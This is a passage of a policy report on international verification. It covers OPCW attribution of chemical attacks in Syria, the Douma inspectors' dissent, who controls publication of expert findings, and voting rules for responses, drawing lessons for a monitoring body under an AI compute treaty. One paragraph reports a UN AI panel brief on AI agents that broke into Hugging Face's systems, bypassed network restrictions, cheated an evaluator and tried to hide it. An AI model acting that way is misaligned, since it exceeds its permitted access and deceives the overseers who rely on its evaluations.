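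The fifth report (OPCW, 2026) describes how investigators linked a damaged cylinder at Kafr Zeita to a particular air force unit. They had the cylinder, and traces of chlorine in its rust and paint were strongest near the neck, which fits gas escaping from the top on impact. Chlorine had also stripped zinc from the broken brass valve, leaving it red-brown. Corrosion fades this colour, but photographs taken about 15 hours after the attack show it clearly. The investigators knew of no attack with such a cylinder since 2014, so they ruled out the possibility that someone had planted an old one.

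A ballistics expert worked out from the dents that the cylinder had hit the ground at about 120 metres a second, at a steep angle. Another expert simulated more than 40,000 drops and found three that fitted:

- a slow helicopter flying above 800 metres
- a fast helicopter above 550 metres
- an aeroplane below 150 metres

Twenty witnesses had seen or heard a helicopter, and the terrain would have forced an aeroplane to take a route that did not match their accounts.

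The team then looked for the helicopter's base among 13 airfields within range. Opposition forces held six of them but flew no crewed aircraft, and Aleppo's airport was too close to the front. Satellite images showed the right type of helicopter at four of the remaining six. Testimony and expert analysis pointed to Hama, where the helicopters were working for the Tiger Forces, a Syrian army unit. Russian aircraft also operated in the area, but the team found no information that Russia took part. It could not establish who had ordered the attack.

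The team names a perpetrator when it has "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was involved. The OPCW (2020) defines this as enough reliable information for an ordinarily prudent person to believe that they were. The International Criminal Court uses the same phrase as its threshold for an arrest warrant, but requires much stronger evidence to convict. The team's reports are therefore closer to well-documented charges than to verdicts.

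The team also has no authority to declare a state in non-compliance. It treats the link between an act and an actor as a question of fact, and leaves governments to decide whether the act broke the law. They have little to decide in chemical weapons cases, because the Convention bans any use under any circumstances. In *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Arms Control Law, 2020), the disarmament researcher Jean Pascal Zanders described the team's first report as the secretariat's first formal charge against a party to the Convention.

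Governments have no vote on the team's reports. The 2018 decision requires the secretariat to send them to the Executive Council and the UN Secretary-General "for their consideration" and does not mention approval. The secretariat must also preserve the evidence and share it with a UN body that prepares criminal cases on Syria. A government that wants to stop the team can withhold evidence, oppose its budget or try to persuade two thirds of those voting at the Conference to end its mandate. The director-general could probably delay a report, since the team works under his authority.

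### Five reports on seven attacks

| Date of report | Attack | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April 2020 | Ltamenah, 24, 25 and 30 March 2017 | Syrian air force dropped sarin bombs on the 24th and 30th, and a chlorine cylinder on a hospital on the 25th |
| 12 April 2021 | Saraqib, 4 February 2018 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine |
| 27 January 2023 | Douma, 7 April 2018 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped two chlorine cylinders, one of which killed 43 people |
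| 22 February 2024 | Marea, 1 September 2015 | Islamic State fired mustard agent from artillery |
| 21 January 2026 | Kafr Zeita, 1 October 2016 | Syrian air force helicopter dropped chlorine, which injured at least 35 people |

For the sarin attacks, the team also had chemical evidence linking the bombs to the Syrian government's sarin, as Arms Control Today's *OPCW Blames Syria for 2017 Attacks* explains. Syria rejected the findings against it and called the Saraqib report "fabricated", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Syria Rejects OPCW Report It Used Chemical Weapons in 2018*.

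The Marea report is some evidence that the team does not automatically blame the Syrian government, but it was not a hard test, because no government defends Islamic State. The team has worked slowly, reporting on seven attacks in six and a half years. Three of the nine attacks on its first list, all from April 2014, still have no report.

### Does the Convention allow attribution?

Russia has never accepted the team's mandate. The OPCW (2023) reports that when the secretariat asked Russia for information about Douma in 2022, Russia replied that the 2018 decision exceeded the Conference's legal powers and that it therefore had no duty to cooperate. In Russia's view, the Convention created a technical organisation that can establish whether an attack took place, but only the Security Council can assign blame. Russia holds that states that wanted to give the OPCW this power should have amended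 the Convention.

The choice of procedure matters because a single vote against an amendment defeats it. If Russia is right that an amendment was needed, any party, including Syria, could have kept the OPCW out of attribution.

The 2018 decision bases the mandate on several provisions. Article VIII of the Convention lets the Conference decide on any matter within the Convention's scope and requires it to review compliance. The secretariat must carry out tasks the Conference delegates to it and tell the Executive Council about doubts over compliance that it can't resolve. An annex also asks investigators of alleged attacks to report information that might identify the origin of the weapons. The UN Charter gives the Security Council "primary" but not sole responsibility for peace, and the team can't punish anyone.

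The argument from the annex is the weakest of these. A weapon's origin does not always identify its user, for example when rebels capture an army's shells, and the annex deals with investigations that begin with a state's formal request. The argument from Article VIII is stronger, because the Conference can hardly review compliance with a ban on use if it may not ask who used the weapons. Russia's vote for the Mechanism in 2015 shows that it did not object in principle to attribution by experts. The vote is consistent with the claim that only the Security Council can authorise such attribution, but that claim also preserves Russia's veto.

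No court has ruled on the dispute. An AI treaty could avoid a similar one by stating that its monitoring body may identify who was responsible for a breach. It could also copy the team's broad definition of a perpetrator, which covers individuals, companies, armed groups and governments involved directly or indirectly. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a state can also be responsible for failing to investigate or punish an attack on its territory. A similar rule would suit the data centre with 50,000 chips. If inspectors could not tell whether the operator or a foreign customer had ordered the run, the host state would still have to investigate and punish whoever did.

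### The dispute over Douma

On 7 April 2018, during a government offensive on the rebel-held town of Douma, an attack killed more than 40 people. Syria denied responsibility and accused a rebel group of staging it. Syria asked for the Fact-Finding Mission three days after the attack, and Russia welcomed the request, according to a copy of the OPCW (2018) interim report. The United States, Britain and France bombed Syrian targets on 14 April, a week before the inspectors reached the site. A finding that no chemical attack had taken place would have embarrassed these three powerful members.

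In March 2019 the mission reported reasonable grounds to believe that someone had used a toxic chemical, probably chlorine, and said it may have come from two yellow cylinders found in the buildings. Two months later, a group of academics critical of Western accounts of the war published a leaked assessment by Ian Henderson, an OPCW engineer. He thought the cylinders had more likely been placed by hand than dropped from an aircraft.

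Later that year WikiLeaks published a June 2018 email in which a second inspector objected to changes in a draft report. He argued that the new wording overstated the evidence for chlorine gas, since the laboratories had found only low levels of chlorinated compounds, which could have come from other sources such as bleach. Leaked minutes also showed that toxicologists consulted that month had doubted that the victims' symptoms matched chlorine. The interim report that the OPCW published in July 2018 left out the disputed wording, but the inspectors' supporters thought the final report returned to it.

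The OPCW's new director-general, Fernando Arias, answered Henderson partly by saying that the assessment pointed towards attribution, which was outside the Fact-Finding Mission's mandate, and that it should go to the new team. This was awkward, because the mission had to study how the cylinders had arrived to decide whether they were the source of the gas. Only the Syrian government and its allies had aircraft over Douma, so a finding that the cylinders had fallen from the air would come close to identifying who had dropped them.

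Arias also commissioned an outside inquiry, which reported in February 2020. It examined the leaks, not the engineering, and found that both men had broken confidentiality rules. It also found that Henderson had only a minor supporting role in the investigation and that the second inspector left before most of the analysis was done. Arias said they were not whistle-blowers but people who could not accept that the evidence did not support their views. Henderson disputed the inquiry's account of his role, and José Bustani, the OPCW's first director-general, urged the organisation to hear the dissenting inspectors.

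When the attribution team took up the case, it considered whether someone had staged the attack, for example by bringing in bodies, placing the cylinders by hand or spreading bleach. It consulted a toxicologist who had not worked on the case, used a third laboratory, had two institutions test-drop cylinders, and simulated almost 80,000 trajectories. It concluded that a helicopter had dropped both cylinders, and that one had burst on a roof and released chlorine into the building below, killing 43 people whom the team identified by name.

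The team could not visit Douma. It also could not re-examine the cylinders, because Syria reported in 2021 that they had been lost in an Israeli air strike. Neither Syria nor Russia supplied evidence for their theory when the team asked. The team also heard reliable accounts of threats against medical staff and other witnesses, but did not use them to decide who was responsible.

The 2023 findings are much better supported than the theory that someone staged the attack, and they address Henderson's main question with more tests and more experts than he had. But his doubts circulated for almost four years before the OPCW published a full technical answer. In the meantime it mostly talked about his role and his breach of the rules, which made it easy to believe it had something to hide. An AI monitoring body could let inspectors attach a signed dissent to a report, with confidential data removed.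 Readers would then see the dissent and the majority's reply together, and inspectors would not need to leak their objections.

### Suspension, and a new government in Damascus

The UN Secretary-General forwarded the first report to the Security Council in April 2020, but the Council took no action. In July the OPCW's Executive Council, which is made up of member governments, condemned the Ltamenah attacks and reasoned that they showed "by direct implication" that Syria had not declared and destroyed all its chemical weapons, according to HSToday. It gave Syria 90 days to declare what it still had. The decision won 29 votes, one more than it needed.

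Syria did not comply. On 21 April 2021, nine days after the Saraqib report, the Conference voted by 87 to 15, with 34 abstentions, to suspend some of Syria's rights, the first time the OPCW had done this to a member. Syria lost its votes in the Conference and the Executive Council, and could no longer stand for election to the Council or hold office. The governments that imposed the suspension made its end depend on an expert's finding. It was to last until the director-general reported that Syria had done what the Council had asked.

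Rebels overthrew President Bashar al-Assad in December 2024. Arias visited Damascus the following February with a member of the attribution team, the first from the team to enter Syria, and the new president promised full access. In September 2025 Syrian officials gave the team documents on Kafr Zeita. This was the first time Syria had cooperated with one of the team's investigations, although security and logistical problems kept investigators from reaching the town.

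In May 2026 inspectors found dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets in Syria (Associated Press, 2026). Some were rockets of the type used in the 2013 attack on Ghouta, near Damascus (Global Issues, *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014 (Al-Monitor, *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge*, 2026). The Syrian state news agency reported that Syria had handed over about 100,000 documents on the old programme by October (Jeles, *Syria submits 100,000 documents on deposed regime’s chemical program*, 2026), and that Dallafior, Arias's successor, praised Syria's cooperation in November (Ibrahim, *OPCW commends Syria's cooperation in destroying chemical weapons from ousted regime*, 2026).

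Syria has also joined the International Partnership Against Impunity for the Use of Chemical Weapons (Deeb 2026, *Syria chemical weapons partnership could strengthen accountability, center says*). France launched this group in January 2018, and its members led the diplomatic campaign for the attribution team (The Trench, *Syria stands formally accused*). Syria's new government benefits from proof of its predecessor's crimes, as Romania's did in 1992, so its help is not neutral. This is less of a concern for physical evidence, such as bombs and rockets, than for testimony.

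### What attribution cost

Attribution probably made Assad's government less cooperative with the OPCW. Syria kept the attribution team out, and in 2021 it refused a visa to a leading member of a separate group of experts checking its chemical weapons declaration, which stalled their talks. But Syria was already hiding weapons when it made that declaration in 2013, five years before the vote on attribution, so the team can't have caused the false declaration. The OPCW lost access to officials who were misleading it, and the new authorities invited the team in within months of the change of government.

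The damage to the organisation's unity is clearer. Members had always passed the budget by consensus until the fight over attribution, and Russia still treats the team as illegal. But neither Russia nor any other state that voted against the mandate left the Convention. Opposition in the main votes fell from 24 states in June 2018 to 15 in April 2021, although many states abstained. The OPCW's credibility suffered more from its handling of the Douma dissent than from its decision to name perpetrators. The undeclared weapons found in 2026 show that Syria's assurances about its stockpile were false, although they do not prove who carried out each attack.

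Syria was fairly easy to accuse, however, because it was isolated and its main protector had no veto at the OPCW. The June 2018 decision also condemned the nerve agent attack in Salisbury that March, which Britain blamed on Russia, but it did not name a culprit. The team has a mandate to investigate such attacks only in Syria. A monitoring body for AI would have to be able to name the United States or China, and no OPCW vote has tested whether governments would give experts that power over states that large.

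## Who decides whether a finding is published

No government has a vote on the OPCW team's reports about Syria, and anyone can read them on the organisation's website. Few international investigators have that much freedom. Depending on the organisation, governments may be able to see a report early, delay it, change its wording or block it. They have the most control over UN sanctions reports and the least over reports by the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

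### One objection can hold back a sanctions report

The UN's panels of experts have worked under tight control. The North Korea panel had to show its reports to the 1718 Committee before they went to the Security Council and then to the public. The committee works by consensus, so one member could hold a report back. In 2011 China blocked a report that described suspected missile trade between North Korea and Iran, but it leaked to the press. In 2018 the experts amended a report after Russia objected to parts of it, and the United States then blocked the amended version.

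Altering a report may do more harm than blocking it. When a report fails to appear, governments know that somebody stopped it and journalists look for a copy, but readers of an altered report can't tell what the experts originally wrote. If a state hosting an unregistered data centre sat on a committee that could block or alter reports, it might never have to use that power. The threat alone could persuade inspectors to replace "above the limit" with "possibly above the limit".

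### What governments can cut from a climate summary

Scientists write a long report for the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, and draft a short summary of it for policymakers. Governments accept the long report as a whole and do not negotiate its text. Representatives of 195 governments approve the summary line by line, as Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) explain in *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*. They decide by consensus, so one delegation can hold up a sentence, but the scientists attend and can reject wording that their chapters do not support.

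Governments can remove a true statement from an IPCC summary more easily than they can insert a false one. At a meeting in Berlin in April 2014, they cut figures showing greenhouse gas emissions by country income group from a summary, though the figures stayed in the full report. Robert Stavins, a Harvard economist who had helped to lead one of the chapters, complained publicly that delegates had protected their countries' interests at the expense of the summary's scientific integrity. Emissions by country group bear on who ought to cut them, and publishing them is about as close as the IPCC comes to assigning responsibility.

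Governments find it hard to disown a summary that they approved themselves. Approval seems to add little time to the process. Pouget and colleagues put a full cycle at five to seven years, but most of that goes into writing and reviewing the long report, and the approval meeting lasts only a week or two. A similar panel on biodiversity takes about three years per assessment, as Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*.

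Governments would find it much harder to approve a finding about one data centre in this way. A report on global warming does not accuse any single country, but the country hosting the data centre could veto every line of the accusation against it. The protection given to the long report is easier to copy. A treaty could bar the council from changing or blocking the inspectors' technical report, whatever governments did to the summary.

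### Restricted reports and leaks at the IAEA

The IAEA's director-general sends his reports on individual countries to the Board as restricted documents. The Board cannot edit them, but it decides whether to release them. In practice, reports on Iran have often reached journalists within hours. News agencies quoted the assessment of 31 May 2025, which led to the finding against Iran, on the day the Board received it.

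Leaks are a poor substitute for publication. A government that leaks a report chooses the journalist and can point them to the passage it likes best. A leak also depends on somebody wanting to embarrass the state the report covers, so a report on a state with few enemies is more likely to stay secret.

The agency covers all the states it inspects in its yearly Safeguards Implementation Report, but the public sees only a summary. Findlay wants the agency to publish the whole report and add more detail about each state's performance. He thinks general assessments have swept the troubling record of some states "under the rug", and that confidentiality should not be a "sacred cow" that prevents the agency from holding them to account.

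The model safeguards agreement of 1972 requires the International Atomic Energy Agency to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency can publish even summarised information about a country's nuclear material only if its Board decides to and the country agrees. West Germany and Japan, which were building up nuclear industries at the time, had worried that inspections would expose their technology to competitors. Companies that train AI models are likely to raise the same objection.

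### Sending every government the data

The CTBTO, the test ban organisation, passes its monitoring data and its analysts' bulletins to all member states that want them, rather than deciding case by case what to release. About 300 stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans and the air, and radioactive particles, and send the data to Vienna. The analysts report an event's time, place and size, but they do not call it a nuclear test, because the treaty leaves "final judgements" about the nature of an event to the member states.

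Since the data flow continuously, no official has to choose which events to announce, and a suspected state gains nothing by lobbying over a particular event. It can still interfere with the stations that collect the data. In August 2019 an explosion near a Russian missile test site at Nyonoksa killed at least five people and released radiation. Within days, several Russian stations that monitor radioactive particles had stopped sending data. A Russian deputy foreign minister said that sharing the data was voluntary, and some of the stations later resumed. Other governments could see the gap at once, and it may have drawn more attention to the accident than the data would have.

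An AI monitoring body could send every party the readings from power meters at registered data centres. The seismic readings used to detect nuclear tests reveal few trade secrets, but detailed power readings show when a company is training a model and for how long, which its competitors would like to know. The body could keep the detailed readings and send out only weekly totals. Governments would then be unable to check its work, because the signs of training are in the short-term pattern of a site's power use, which a weekly total hides.

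Leaving the judgement to governments is also a problem because most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models, according to the July report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026). If an AI body distributed data without interpreting them, American and Chinese analysts would interpret the data on each other's data centres, and most other governments would have to choose which analysts to believe.

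### An AI panel that needs nobody's approval

The UN panel that wrote the July report publishes without government approval. Its founding resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), contains no step at which governments approve a text, though the co-chairs meet the Assembly up to twice a year to hear governments' views. People have often compared the panel with the IPCC, as United Nations University notes in *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (2025), but governments have a much smaller role in the UN panel. The resolution provides for 40 experts who serve in a personal capacity for three years. They produce one "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report a year, with thematic briefs when they think them necessary, and they do not cover military AI.

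Researchers had suggested giving governments more control. Pouget and colleagues recommended that the UN write its AI reports jointly with governments, on the IPCC's model, and leave quick assessments of the most advanced systems to a separate group of scientists. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed a compromise in which a council of 40 governments would review the experts' annual report. A government that disagreed with a passage could add a dissenting footnote, but changing the text would require two thirds of the council, or 27 governments.

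Under this proposal, an accused state with a few allies could annotate a finding but not rewrite it. The proposal's weak point is the council's final vote on the whole report. Approval would need a two-thirds majority if the council could not reach consensus, so 14 governments could block it. Morse and colleagues limit the damage by letting the experts' working groups release their own reports as preliminary drafts before governments are involved.

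The General Assembly did not create such a council. Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, says the bloc wanted a limited channel through which governments could guide the panel's administration, while countries of the Global North opposed any channel for government influence. The panel is independent partly because negotiators could not agree on detailed principles and passed a vague resolution that left it to write its own procedures. The Assembly appointed the members in February 2026 by a vote of 117 to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to the United Nations.

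The panel first met on 3 March and released its preliminary report on 1 July. It states it had "full discretion" over the content, which represents a broad consensus but does not commit every member to every point. UN staff support the panel but do not review or approve its findings, according to the United Nations' *FAQ*.

On 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York, the panel used its freedom to publish a brief on a more sensitive subject, the incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems. *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how agents bypassed network restrictions between May and July, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. In the accompanying press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), the panel warned that stopping this incident did not guarantee that humans could control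 more capable agents. No government had to agree to the panel's criticism of a prominent American company.

The brief came out as an "advance unedited version". The panel plans to post updates at the same address and list the earlier versions below them, so readers can see what changed. If a sanctions panel had done this in 2018, readers could have seen which passages Russia objected to.

Thematic briefs can be published quickly, but Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than annual reports. It is also unclear how the panel settles disagreements. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, argue that the July report smooths over differences that the panel has a mandate to document. They ask the panel to publish its method, including how it treats minority views. They also doubt whether states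 have been kept from filtering its reports, but the resolution gives states no direct means of filtering them.

Governments can influence the panel indirectly. They appoint its members, and Germany, Japan and Spain help fund it. The General Assembly may also reconsider the panel's terms during a review due in 2027, the same year as the second annual report. Panel members who want the panel to continue may write that report with the review in mind.

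The panel is an incomplete model for a monitoring body because it has no inspectors. Its September brief relied on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face and on an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. No state had opened a secret facility to the panel, and none faced a finding that it had broken a treaty. Governments may be more wary of experts who can inspect secret facilities and report treaty violations.

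| Document | Who can delay or stop its release | Who can change its wording |
|---|---|---|
| UN panel's report on North Korea | Any of the 15 committee members | The experts, sometimes under pressure |
| IPCC summary | Any government that withholds its agreement | Governments, if the scientists accept the change |
| IAEA report on a country | The Board | The director-general |
| CTBTO data and bulletins | Nobody case by case, but a state can cut off its stations | The analysts, for bulletins |
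| UN AI panel's report | The panel | The panel |

### Speed, pressure and access

A training run that breaks a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP can finish within a month, so if a council debated a finding for two months, the model could exist before the finding was published. Automatic publication after 30 days could also be too late. Other governments need the finding sooner than the public does, because they decide how to respond. The monitoring body could send it to every party immediately and publish it later, which would remove much of the conflict between speed and care.

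Letting the head of the expert body decide what to publish can be the fastest arrangement, but governments can then ask the head to withhold any unpublished report. The head can also use this power for their own purposes, as ElBaradei did in his dispute with Egypt's ambassador. A fixed rule for publication would protect the head from such requests and remove that bargaining power.

A government that cannot stop a report will try to change its contents or argue that the inspectors have not reached a finding yet. Automatic publication therefore needs a precise trigger. If the timetable began when inspectors finished their draft, they could delay publication by putting off finishing it. Starting it on the day they left the site would let everyone know when to expect a report, even if the inspectors had to say in it that their analysis was incomplete.

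False alarms are the best argument against publishing every finding automatically, since most alarms from a single test at each of 200 sites would be wrong. A vote of governments would do little to separate true alarms from false ones, because the governments would have the same evidence as the experts and would tend to block alarms about their allies, whether or not the alarms were correct. Experts who could wait for a second test or a site visit would filter the alarms better.

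States also consider possible publication when deciding how much to show inspectors. The European Committee for the Prevention of Torture accepted strict confidentiality in exchange for unusual access. Under a 1987 convention, its members may enter any prison or police station in the participating countries, but the committee can publish its report only if the government asks it to. Most governments do, and some have agreed to publication in advance. If a state refuses to cooperate or to improve conditions, the committee can make a public statement by a two-thirds vote of its members, after hearing the state's views. It has made such statements about Turkey, Russia, Greece, Belgium and Bulgaria.

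Russia withheld most of the committee's reports, so the public learned little of what inspectors saw there. Still, the committee could enter Russian prisons and press officials to change them, and it might not have had that access if every report had been public.

Confidentiality of this kind would suit an AI agreement less well. A government can improve its prisons whether or not its neighbours know what condition they are in. But states limit their own AI training partly because they expect rivals to do the same, and they can't rely on this if the monitoring body hides a breach from them. Every party would have to receive the findings, even if it promised to keep them private. The IAEA's experience suggests that the findings would leak once more than a hundred governments had copies.

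### Delays, replies and confidential annexes

Publishing findings automatically after a fixed delay gives the accused state time to answer while keeping publication certain. The World Trade Organization has long published its rulings this way. A dispute panel sends a draft to both sides, must discuss their comments in its final report, and then releases the report to all members and the public without a vote on its release. Panels have published rulings against the United States, China and the European Union.

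For the data centre, a 30-day delay would let the host state correct mistakes or halt the run. It would also let the operator destroy evidence, so inspectors would have to copy the logs before they sent the state a draft. The council could be allowed to extend the delay once, by another 30 days, if governments were close to a settlement. If an extension required 28 of 41 votes, as decisions at the OPCW do, the accused state and a dozen allies could not obtain it alone. After the extension, the report would appear whether or not the governments had settled.

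The state's reply should appear in the report itself. Iran has often answered the IAEA's reports in letters that the agency circulates separately, so readers of the reports may never see them. The MSMT prints only replies that contain new information. An AI body could instead print every reply, up to a fixed length, next to the inspectors' answer, so that inspectors wouldn't have to judge which replies deserve space. If a state sent nothing by the deadline, the report would be published without a reply.

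Trade secrets and detection methods could go into a confidential annex, with a public summary of the finding. But the summary could still reveal confidential details indirectly. If it stated that the data centre could have performed at most 4.3 × 10²⁶ operations in 100 days, anyone who knew that each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second could calculate that the site had about 50,000 chips. The inspectors could instead publish the estimated size of the run and its margin of error, and leave the duration in the annex.

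Someone must also decide what belongs in the annex. If the accused state decides, it can declare the whole finding a trade secret. If the inspectors decide alone, companies may not trust them with their logs. The treaty could settle most of this in advance by listing facts that can never be secret, such as the estimated size of the run, the probability that it exceeded the limit, and any refusal to cooperate. The host state could propose withholding other details, and an outside reviewer, appointed before any dispute arose, could rule on those proposals within the 30 days.

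Governments will suspect that a summary misrepresents an annex they can't read. To address this, experts from any party could read the annex in a secure room without taking copies. That would lower the risk of leaks, though a visitor could still remember a lot about a competitor's data centre.

A government that can't block a report can still have its dissent recorded. The International AI Safety Report, which Britain commissioned in 2023 and Yoshua Bengio chairs, set up an advisory panel of representatives from 30 countries, the EU and the UN. The UK government's *International scientific report on advanced AI safety principles and procedures* gave the chair the final decision if the panel could not agree. Pouget and colleagues report that Ireland's representative thought the tone of the interim report was "excessively negative", and that a brief note of dissent recorded this. The report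 was published with its text unchanged.

An accused superpower would probably not be satisfied with adding a note, and its allies might all add notes too. But each note would name the government behind it, and the finding would stay as the inspectors wrote it. An inspector's dissent should carry more weight with readers than a government's, because the inspector has seen the evidence.

A state can escape all these rules by refusing to admit the inspectors, who would then have little to publish. They could still publish the refusal itself within days, without waiting for review, because a notice giving the building, the date of the request and the government's refusal would contain no trade secrets and no estimate that might prove wrong.

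## Choosing the response: voting rules after a finding

Publishing a finding does not undo a breach. If the data centre with 50,000 chips has trained a model above the limit, the model still exists after the inspectors' report comes out, and governments have to decide what to do about it and about the state that hosts it.

### From a request to an embargo

The mildest response is to ask a state to correct the problem by a set date, as the Executive Council does under the Chemical Weapons Convention. If the state does not, the Conference can suspend some of its rights, as it did with Syria, or recommend that the other parties take collective measures against it. The IAEA can end its technical help and ask for the return of material it supplied. Neither organisation can order an embargo, but the Security Council can. Governments can also act on their own, through sanctions, export controls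 or criminal courts.

An AI agreement could have a similar ladder. The council might first order the operator to preserve its logs and the new model, then send inspectors to the site every day, then stop chip deliveries to that operator, and finally to the whole country. The last two steps would depend on the few countries that make advanced chips or the machines that produce them. An embargo would fail without those countries, however many others had voted for it.

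### How many members can stop a response

The table shows how many members it takes to block a response under each of five voting rules. A member can withhold support by voting against the response, abstaining or not attending.

| Body and rule | What a response needs | Smallest group that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| UN sanctions committee, 15 members: consensus | No objection | One member |
| UN Security Council, 15 members | Nine votes, and no permanent member against | One permanent member voting against, or any seven members withholding support |
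| OPCW Executive Council, 41 members: two thirds of all members | 28 votes | 14 members withholding support |
| IAEA Board, 35 members: majority of those voting | More votes for than against | As many votes against as there are in favour |
| WTO dispute rulings, more than 160 members: negative consensus | One member that insists on it | Every member present |

In the Security Council, seven abstentions leave at most eight votes, one short of the nine required. In the OPCW's Executive Council, fourteen abstentions leave at most 27 votes, again one short. The 2020 decision against Syria would have failed if just two of its supporters had abstained.

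The rules also differ in how openly a member must act to block a decision. A permanent member must cast its veto in public, and since 2022 the General Assembly has met after each veto to debate it. A member of a sanctions committee can hold up a decision in private. At the OPCW, fourteen members can defeat a proposal without any of them having to defend the accused state.

Negative consensus leaves the accused state and its allies with almost no power to block a response, because they would have to persuade the accuser to drop its own case.

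### Trade rulings that stand unless everyone objects

Until 1995 the world trade system adopted rulings by ordinary consensus, so a country that lost a case could block the ruling. Panels found in 1993 and again in 1994 that the European Community's banana import rules broke trade law, and the Community blocked the adoption of both reports.

The World Trade Organization (WTO), founded in 1995, switched to negative consensus. Members now adopt a panel's report within 60 days of its circulation unless they all agree to reject it or one side appeals. Europe lost the banana dispute again in 1997, and under the new rule it could not block the result. In 1999 the WTO authorised the United States to retaliate against $191.4 million of European trade a year.

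Negative consensus also applies to that last step, so the loser can't block the retaliation. Arbitrators limit it to the harm the winner has suffered. The winner carries it out by raising its own tariffs, so it needs no help from third countries, which is a large part of why it works. Even so, Europe took years to settle the dispute.

The weak point was the appointment of judges. A losing country can appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats, and members can't adopt the panel's report until the appeal is over. But members appoint the judges by ordinary consensus. The United States complained that the judges were exceeding their powers, and from 2017 it blocked new appointments. In December 2019 the Appellate Body fell below the three judges it needs to hear a case.

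A country that lost could now appeal to a court that was unable to sit, and the ruling against it would never take effect. Indonesia did so in December 2022, after a panel ruled against its ban on exporting nickel ore, and the United States followed the next month, after panels ruled against its steel and aluminium tariffs. The European Union, China and some other members have agreed to settle appeals among themselves by arbitration, but that agreement doesn't bind countries that haven't joined it.

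One member disabled the negative consensus rule without changing it, by objecting at a different step where ordinary consensus still applied. A state that can't block an automatic response will look for a step it can block, so the drafters of an AI agreement would have to check every appointment, budget and appeal on which the response depends.

### The return of UN sanctions on Iran

The snapback provision in the 2015 Iran deal reversed the Security Council's usual default, so that sanctions would return unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A government that complained of "significant non-performance" did not need an IAEA finding to trigger it, although there was one in 2025.

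France, Germany and Britain complained on 28 August 2025, starting a 30-day period. The provision was due to lapse on 18 October. On 19 September the Council voted on a draft that would have kept the sanctions suspended. Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan voted for it, nine members voted against and two abstained (Mishra, 2025). A second draft, to prolong the relief, failed a week later by the same margin, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action*. The sanctions returned on 27 September.

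Both drafts got only four of the nine votes they needed, so they would have failed even if nobody had held a veto. The reversed default still decided the outcome. If imposing sanctions had required a new resolution, the nine members who opposed the relief would have had just enough votes to pass it, but Russia or China would have vetoed it.

The snapback was also fast, taking 30 days. By contrast, Goldschmidt (2018) points out in *Nuclear Nonproliferation* that the Council first passed a binding resolution on Iran in December 2006, three years after the inspectors' damning report of November 2003. By then Iran had built much of what the resolution told it to stop using.

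The United Nations' *UN / IRAN SNAPBACK* records that Iran's ambassador called the vote of 19 September unlawful and said his country recognised no obligation to implement it. Russia and China took a similar position and were still acting on it a year later. The sanctions panel had never started work, and its mandate was due to expire in late September 2026. The United States proposed extending it for a year, but Russia and China vetoed the extension on 17 September, according to Nichols (2026), *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*. Eleven of the fifteen members voted in favour, which would have been enough under the OPCW's two-thirds rule.

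The two sides no longer agree on whether the old UN sanctions on Iran are in force. According to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026), Russia's delegation maintained that the Council had finished with the subject when the resolution behind the 2015 deal expired. France replied that the Secretary-General had acknowledged their return. Two weeks after the veto, Britain's ambassador told the General Assembly that the sanctions were "binding on every Member State", according to *UK Says UN Sanctions on Iran Remain in Force* (2026). A company in Moscow or Shanghai that trades with Iran has little reason to fear prosecution, since its own government would have to bring the case.

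Washington told the Council it would now concentrate on finding a chair for the sanctions committee and updating the list of people under sanctions. By 1 October it was also pressing for a new multilateral body to monitor the sanctions, as Massoud (2026) reports in *US pushes for new UN multilateral body to monitor Iran sanctions*. One possibility is a team of France, Germany, Britain and the United States, modeled on the group that monitors North Korea, according to the Associated Press' *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026).

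It is too early to say whether the sanctions have changed Iran's conduct, and a war has made it nearly impossible to tell. Inspectors have not been able to check Iran's stock of 440.9 kilograms of highly enriched uranium since Israel and the United States struck its nuclear sites in June 2025. The snapback restored a legal obligation over the objections of two permanent members, as its drafters intended. But it could not make those two members enforce the obligation, and the effect of the sanctions depends heavily on them because they are Iran's neighbours and customers.

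### Goldschmidt's standing resolution

The snapback applied to one country. Goldschmidt, the former head of IAEA safeguards, has published several versions of a proposal that the Security Council adopt a rule for every country before anyone knows whom it will affect.

Goldschmidt's *The Urgent Need to Strengthen the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* (2006) proposed three measures that would start automatically once the IAEA found a state in non-compliance. Inspectors would get access to any place, document or person until they could conclude that the state had declared everything. The state would have 60 days to accept safeguards that continued even if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It would also have to suspend sensitive work, such as enriching uranium, for ten years, and the UN Security Council could renew the suspension. Goldschmidt stressed that none of this would trigger sanctions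 or violence.

The next version was harsher. Shortly before the treaty's review conference of 2010, Goldschmidt, in *Safeguards Noncompliance*, set out a sequence for states that did not cooperate:

1. At the agency's request, the Council would automatically order the state to give inspectors the extra access.
2. If the director-general could not report within 60 days that the state was fully complying, the Council would order it to stop enriching uranium and separating plutonium.
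3. If the state still refused, the Council would call on all countries to suspend military cooperation with it, including arms supplies.

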